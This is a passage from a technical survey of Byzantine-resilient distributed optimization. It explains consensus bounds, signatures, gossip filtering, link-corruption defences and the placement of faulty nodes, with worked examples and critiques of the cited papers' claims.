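Repeating a gradient computation on several agents requires data that the server is allowed to copy to them. Li, Allouah and colleagues contrast their setting with federated learning, where the data start out on the agents' own devices. Hospitals that can't share patient records, for example, can't compute one another's gradients. Storage can also be a problem, since LAD needs a full copy of the data on every device.

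Honest agents must get exactly the same answer from the same data. Ordinary computer arithmetic does not guarantee this, because rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. If honest agents add their numbers in different orders, a strict vote may produce no majority, and an interactive search may eliminate an honest agent. The server could ignore small differences, but then a faulty agent could hide an error of that size. Hofmeister and colleagues assume that gradients take only finitely many values, while Jain and colleagues leave rounding and numerical stability out of their analysis. Agents that use random samples of the data must also draw the same samples.

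The server must be trustworthy, an assumption that *ByzShield*, another defence based on redundancy, states explicitly. This matters even more in the interactive schemes, where the server uses its own computation to decide which agents are faulty. The server's data must also be sound. If a piece of it contains false examples, all honest agents that process that piece will agree on the same misleading gradient.

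A computation can't be repeated on several agents when only one of them can make the measurement it needs. In the shared-function form, only agent i can shift xᵢ, and if that agent is faulty, it can send another false value when asked again. Sometimes the group can add equipment, such as more monitors on the same network path. Each extra monitor repeats a row of the measurement matrix A, and if the original rows determine all the unknowns, 2q + 1 copies of each row always satisfy the balance condition.

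## What changes when agents cannot all hear the same broadcast

In a data centre, one server sees every report. Without a server, agents must get reports directly from one another, and a broadcast guarantees that they all receive the same ones. The honest agents in Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's algorithm therefore always hold the same gradient estimate. Over private links, their estimates may differ because a faulty agent can send a different number to each neighbour.

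Suppose five agents measure the same slope, whose true value is 3. The three honest agents' averages so far are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2. The two faulty agents report averages of 0 to agent 1, which gets a median of 2.9, and averages of 100 to agent 2, which gets a median of 3.2.

Under the balance condition, ℓ1 decoding of exact honest reports returns v whatever the false reports contain, so agents that receive different false reports still recover the same v. Exact decoding therefore needs only a network that delivers every honest report to every honest agent. In the example, both medians approach 3 as the honest averages settle.

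Inconsistent messages do more harm when costs are private, because the group has to choose a single x and the honest reports may not determine it. Suppose three honest people live at 0, 1 and 2 on a road, and a faulty fourth person tells one neighbour that they live at 9 and another that they live at −9. If both neighbours use the trimmed mean with q = 1, the first chooses 1.5 and the second chooses 0.5.

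### How many agents it takes to agree

In the consensus problem, every agent starts with an input, and all honest agents must settle on the same output, which must be the input of some honest agent. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, give the two classical conditions for networks with two-way links. Together they are necessary and sufficient when agents can't sign their messages:

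- n ≥ 3q + 1.
- The connectivity is at least 2q + 1, which means that nobody can cut the network in two by removing 2q agents or fewer.

Three agents cannot tolerate even one fault. Suppose agent 1 has input 0, agent 3 has input 1, and agent 2 is faulty. Agent 2 tells agent 1 that its own input is 0 and that agent 3 also reported 0. It tells agent 3 that its own input is 1 and that agent 1 also reported 1. Agent 1 has heard a 1 directly from agent 3, so it knows that agent 2 or agent 3 is lying. If agent 3 is lying, both honest agents have input 0, and the output must be 0. Agent 1 cannot rule this out, so it has to choose 0. By the same reasoning, agent 3 has to choose 1, and the honest agents disagree. More messages do not help, because agent 2 can keep sending each agent messages that fit what it said before. The argument extends to any group with n ≤ 3q by splitting it into three smaller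 groups of at most q agents, each of which takes the place of one agent.

The connectivity condition concerns messages that other agents relay. If a message can travel only through 2q intermediaries, q faulty ones can deliver one version while q honest ones deliver another, and the recipient cannot tell which is correct. With 2q + 1 separate routes, most copies are correct.

Some links work in only one direction, for example when one radio is stronger than another. Tseng and Vaidya show that the connectivity condition is then no longer necessary, though n ≥ 3q + 1 still is, and give the exact condition that replaces it. For every way of removing at most q agents and dividing the rest into L, C and R, where only C may be empty, either R must receive messages directly from more than q agents in L and C combined, or L must receive them directly from more than q agents in C and R combined. It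 follows that if q is at least 1, every agent needs direct links from at least 2q + 1 others.

### What signatures add

A digital signature lets every recipient check who wrote a message, even after others have forwarded it. In the three-agent example, agent 2 could not claim that agent 3 had reported 0, because it could not forge agent 3's signature. It could still send a signed 0 to agent 1 and a signed 1 to agent 3, but the two honest agents would discover this by forwarding the signed messages to each other. Signatures also reduce the number of separate routes needed for relaying to q + 1, because a signed message needs only one route of honest relays.

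A signed report can still be false. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, calculate how much evidence an honest agent can still rely on. In their model, every agent draws independent random samples whose distribution depends on which of two hypotheses is true, and one honest agent has to decide which it is. Its chance of error can fall exponentially with the number of samples per agent, and their theorem gives the fastest rate that any method can guarantee.

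If all agents have direct links to one another, this is the rate the target would get without the samples of the 2q other agents whose loss would do the most harm. With ten equally informative agents, two of them faulty, the rate is that of six honest agents, so the target needs about 1.7 times as many samples as it would if it could trust all ten. Even with signatures, the loss is 2q instead of q because, as in the support condition for decoding, two explanations can fit the same messages, each with a different set of q faulty agents.

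In a sparse network, the target may lose more evidence. For each pair of explanations, suppose we remove the agents that are faulty under both, along with every link between an agent that is faulty only under the first and an agent that is faulty only under the second. The target can rely on the samples of agents that are faulty under neither explanation and still have a path to it. Two networks with the same connectivity can therefore differ in how much evidence they leave the target, depending on which agents have the informative samples.

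The method that reaches this limit requires that, for n − 1 rounds, every agent forward everything it has received. Mallick and Chebolu place no limit on message size or computing time, so the result describes only what is possible in principle.

### Saving messages by overhearing

Radio provides a broadcast when all agents are within range of one another, which is called a single-hop network. Zhang and Tseng (2020), in *Echo-CGC*, use this broadcast to save power, since a radio's energy use grows with the number of bits it sends. They assume that every message arrives intact and that no agent can impersonate another. A faulty agent can send a false gradient, but the server and all other agents receive the same one.

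All agents draw random examples from the same data, so their gradients are similar, and a later agent can often describe its own gradient by referring to earlier ones. A round goes as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the current x, and each agent computes a noisy gradient.
2. The agents transmit in a fixed order. The first sends its whole gradient.
3. Each later agent finds the combination of the full gradients it has overheard that comes closest to its own.
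4. If the difference is at most r times the length of its own gradient, the agent sends an "echo": the coefficients, the names of the agents it refers to, and a factor that corrects the length. Otherwise it sends its whole gradient.
5. The server rebuilds the gradients from the echoes, applies the norm-cap filter, which shortens the q longest, and takes a descent step.

Suppose the first agent sends (4, 3, 0), the second has (4, 3, 1), and r = 0.2. The multiple of the first gradient closest to the second is (4, 3, 0), and the difference between them is 0.196 times the length of the second gradient. This is less than r, so the second agent sends only the coefficient 1 and the factor 1.02, from which the server rebuilds (4.08, 3.06, 0). The echo would be just as short if the gradients had a million entries.

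This scheme would fail over private links, because a faulty agent could send one vector to the server and another to its neighbours. The server would then rebuild the wrong gradient from an honest agent's echo. A false gradient doesn't cause this error when everyone hears the same broadcast, because an honest agent refers to it only if the resulting combination is close to its own gradient. The server can also identify an agent as faulty if its echo refers to a message nobody sent.

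Let H and c again be the gradient's fastest rate of change and the smallest curvature, here of the common cost function. Zhang and Tseng prove convergence if

q/n < c/(4.12H),

which is at most 24%. They also assume that the typical error of an honest gradient is less than 1/√n of the true gradient's length, or 10% for 100 agents.

The paper puts the saving in communication at up to about 80%, based on a formula rather than an experiment. For 100 agents, 10% of them faulty, with 10% noise and H = c, the formula gives 78%. The saving rises to 96% if the noise is 5% and falls to 44% if c/H is 0.75. The paper's closing example claims a saving of at least 75% with 20% of the agents faulty, but the formula does not guarantee any saving in that case.

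The formula also uses the largest r that the convergence theorem allows, about 0.54 in the 78% case. At that value, the guaranteed speed of convergence is zero. With r = 0.4, which leaves some margin, the guaranteed saving is 64%. The real saving could be higher, because the formula uses a cautious estimate of how many agents can send echoes.

### Descent without a server

On private links, each agent can keep its own copy of x and try to hold it close to the others' copies while moving downhill. Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent*, do this for private costs that satisfy 2q-redundancy, on a network where every pair of agents has a link. In each round, an honest agent does the following:

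1. It sends its copy of x, and the gradient of its own cost there, to every other agent.
2. For each entry of x, it drops the q largest and q smallest values it has received and averages the rest with its own.
3. It drops the q longest gradients and adds up the others.
4. It takes a small step from the average in step 2 against the sum in step 3.

Faulty agents can send different vectors to everyone, so two honest agents may compute different averages and different sums. Step 2 nevertheless shrinks old disagreements by a constant factor per round, and new ones are at most proportional to the step size. Since the step size goes to zero, so do the disagreements. Every honest copy converges to the exact minimum of the honest total if

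q/n < 1/(1 + 2√d · H/c),

where H now refers to the honest agents' gradients and c to the curvature of their average cost. The right-hand side never exceeds one third, so the method always satisfies n ≥ 3q + 1. But the factor √d, which the server versions of this filter do not have, makes the guarantee very weak for large models. With a million unknowns and H = c, it allows one faulty agent in about 2,000.

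Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, avoid this factor with a method that exchanges only copies of x. Each agent discards the q copies farthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then jumps to the nearest point that minimises its own cost. In the earlier map example, an agent with the cost (x₁ − 3)² always keeps x₁ at 3 and learns x₂ from the others. Redundancy ensures that the honest agents' sets of best points all contain the group's minimum, so the jump never takes an agent further from it. The method requires

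q/(n − q) < (1 − √(1 + c/H))².

The table gives the largest share of faulty agents that each guarantee allows.

| H/c | Gradient method, d = 1 | Gradient method, d = 100 | Jumping to own best points, any d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.8% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 11% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Finding the nearest best point can take much more computation than a gradient, although for linear regression there is a formula.

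### Agreeing on the reports first

The agents can first agree on which reports to use, instead of correcting disagreements round by round. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a system called DFL-C, intended for groups such as robots that must not classify the same target differently. DFL-C allows messages to take arbitrarily long to arrive and requires n to be at least 3q + 1.

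Each agent trains the model on its own data and sends its update to all the others, who forward what they received. An agent declares itself ready to accept a version only after n − q agents have forwarded it. Two conflicting versions cannot both pass this test, because any two sets of n − q agents share at least n − 2q members. That is at least q + 1, so at least one honest agent would have had to forward both. The agents then vote on which updates to include. All honest agents end up with the same set of at least n − q updates, apply the same weighted average and get the same model.

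At most q of these updates are false, so their share is at most q/(n − q), which is below one half. If three of ten agents are faulty, the share of false updates can rise from 30% to 43%. The agents can't avoid this by waiting for all ten updates, because a faulty agent may never send one, and the others can't tell it from an honest agent with a slow link.

In DFL-C, Li and colleagues weight each update by how close it is to the others and how steady its sender has been. An agent caught sending conflicting versions of an update gets a weight of zero for a number of rounds. In one test, ten agents learned to recognise items of clothing from unevenly divided data, with the faulty agents training on wrong labels. DFL-C reached 68% accuracy. BALANCE, an existing method in which each agent uses only its neighbours' updates, averaged 55%, with individual agents ranging from 35% to 69%. Faults explain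 only part of this gap, since the figures were 69% and 63% when no agents were faulty. Each BALANCE agent received updates from only five neighbours, whereas DFL-C used updates from the whole group.

Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and up to tens of seconds for larger ones. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with training time. That is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours, but less clear on graphics processors, where a round took 3–10 seconds. The number of messages grows quickly with the number of agents, and Li and colleagues tested only 4 to 13 agents.

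### Sparse networks

Large networks rarely have a link between every pair of agents, so agents usually rely on gossip, in which each one repeatedly moves its values towards those of its neighbours until the whole network approaches the average. Limiting the total number of faulty agents no longer protects every agent, because a small faulty minority may make up most of one agent's neighbours.

The usual defence is local filtering, in which each agent trims the values it receives from its neighbours. This works only if honest information can still spread through the network after trimming. Suppose there are two clusters of ten honest agents, one at 0 and the other at 1, and each agent has one link to the other cluster. With q = 1, each agent discards the highest and lowest values it receives. Every agent at 0 therefore discards the only 1 it receives, every agent at 1 discards the only 0,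 and the clusters never agree.

A condition known as r-robustness excludes such networks. For any two separate, non-empty sets of agents, at least one agent must have r or more neighbours outside its own set. Many filtering methods need r = 2q + 1, but the two clusters have only r = 1. Lee and Panagou (2026) note in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that checking the condition is coNP-complete, so no efficient test exists unless P = NP.

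Even in a suitable network, local filtering usually doesn't reach the minimum of the honest agents' total cost. It brings them into the region spanned by their individual best points, according to a review in Liu, Tang and Mei (2025), *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks*. One method in the review does reach the minimum, but it needs redundancy in both the network and the cost functions.

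Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, ask how many faulty neighbours any gossip method can tolerate. Let b be the largest number of faulty neighbours that any honest agent has, when all links count equally. Let μ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, a number that is zero if that part is in two pieces and grows as it becomes harder to split. (It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, the matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link.) They prove that if a guarantee depends only on b and μ, it must require

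2b < μ.

Beyond this limit, no method can guarantee on every network that the honest agents will move closer, on average, to their original mean.

Three clusters of ten agents illustrate the limit. Every agent is linked to its whole cluster and to three agents in each of the other clusters, and one entire cluster is faulty. The honest part has μ = 6, and b is 3, so 2b = μ. Suppose an honest agent at 0 hears 1 from one neighbouring cluster and −1 from the other. The honest mean is 1/2 if the cluster at −1 is faulty, and −1/2 if the cluster at 1 is faulty. Any move that reduces the agent's error in one case increases it in the other. The agent has 12 honest neighbours and only three faulty ones, but nine of the honest ones are in its own cluster and can't tell which case holds either.

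When every pair of agents is linked, μ equals the number of honest agents and b equals q, so the limit becomes q < n/3, which matches the classical condition. A ring of ten honest agents has μ = 0.38, which is too small to tolerate even one faulty neighbour. Some methods may still work on some networks beyond this limit, and a guarantee based on a different property of the network could also hold beyond it.

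Gaucher and colleagues give a practical rule that comes within a factor of two of the limit. An agent computes the difference between its own value and each neighbour's, and shortens every difference longer than the 2b-th longest to that length. It then takes a small step in the direction of their sum. If an agent at 0 hears 1, 2, −1, 3 and 50, and b is 1, it treats the 50 as a 3. This works if 4b < μ, or q < n/5 when every pair of agents is linked. An earlier method is guaranteed to work only up to about 1% faulty agents when 100 are honest. It is not known whether a practical rule can reach 2b < μ, since the rule that does reach it has to know which agents are faulty.

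A single step with this rule brings the honest agents closer to their original mean on average, but many steps may not. Each step reduces their disagreement and also lets the faulty agents shift the mean a little, and these shifts add up. In a network where every pair has a link, the squared total shift is at most

4δ/(1 − δ)² × the initial variance, where δ = 4b/μ.

This is about half the initial variance if δ is 0.1 and eight times it if δ is 0.5, so in the second case the agents may agree on a value further from the true mean than their starting values were.

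A sparse network is often weakest where two loosely linked halves meet, and Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that pushes the two halves' values apart. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack disrupted three other gossip methods more than two existing attacks did, while their own rule remained highly resilient.

### When the links are at fault

Sometimes all the agents are honest, but an attacker alters their messages in transit. This problem is easier in one respect, because every message was true when its sender wrote it.

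Lee and Panagou use repeated copies of messages to recover them exactly. Their agents learn by trial and error how to act for the group's benefit, and average their estimates with one another as they learn. An attacker can corrupt at most q transmissions per round. Each agent sends its message to its neighbours, who forward it to their own neighbours, so a recipient may get several copies. The recipient uses the most common version if at least r − q copies of it arrive, where r is greater than 2q.

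This requires every pair of agents to have either at least r separate routes of one or two links, or at most r − 2q − 1. The pairs with at least r routes must connect the whole network. Agents in these pairs always receive at least r − q true copies of each other's messages, and the attacker can produce at most q false ones, which is too few. For any other pair, true and false copies together number at most r − q − 1, so neither agent uses the other's message. Two agents therefore always make the same decision about each other, and this symmetry keeps the network's average unbiased. With linear models and standard conditions on the learning process, the agents reach the same limits as they would without an attack.

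This condition is easy to check. Adding the matrix that has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere to its square gives the number of routes of one or two links between each pair of agents, and the time for the whole test grows only as n³. A suitable network is also easy to build by choosing r agents as hubs and linking each hub to every other agent. For ten agents, this takes three hubs and 24 of the 45 possible links when q = 1, and five hubs and 35 links when q = 2.

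In simulations, ten agents learned to form a circle while an attacker corrupted one or two links in each round. The method earned as much reward as ordinary learning did without an attack, and more than two methods based on trimmed means. The attacked links always involved agent 1, so the experiment tested only one pattern of attack, although the theorem covers all of them. Neither the theorem nor the experiment covers faulty agents, since a false message from the sender would be repeated in every copy.

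Liu and colleagues consider corrupted links when costs change over time and agents can only measure function values. The agents estimate gradients by perturbation, either in a random direction or one coordinate at a time. The attacker can choose different links in every round, but each agent knows some of its incoming links to be safe. It accepts a message from any other link only if every entry lies within the range of its own value and those from the safe links. For example, an agent with value 3 that receives 2 and 5 over safe links would accept a 4 from another link but reject a 9.

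The agent then replaces each accepted message with a mixture of the safe values, so a false message can change only how much weight each safe value gets. The agents correct for these weights by exchanging a few numbers over protected channels, which lets them minimise the plain sum of their costs instead of an unknown weighted sum. Liu and colleagues prove that the average excess cost per round goes to zero if the best point does not move too much. Because the agents mix only safe values, this guarantee also requires the safe links to connect the whole network over every window of a fixed number of rounds.

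### Where the faulty agents are

On a sparse network, the harm depends on both how many agents are faulty and which ones. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, simulated 50 agents, five of them faulty, learning to recognise handwritten digits by plain averaging with their neighbours. They compared six kinds of network in which agents had four or five neighbours on average. With the most harmful placements they found, accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in every kind of network, compared with 13 to 20 points for random placements.

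The difference was smallest, about one point, in a network of similar, well-linked groups. It was largest, nearly eight points, in a network with a dense core and a sparse edge, where a random choice usually picks agents at the edge. When every pair of agents has a link, placement makes no difference. A defence tested only against randomly placed faults on a sparse network may therefore look stronger than it is. Gaucher and colleagues' condition partly reflects placement, because both b and μ depend on which agents are faulty. The same network can satisfy 4b < μ when the faulty agents are spread out and violate it when they surround one honest agent.
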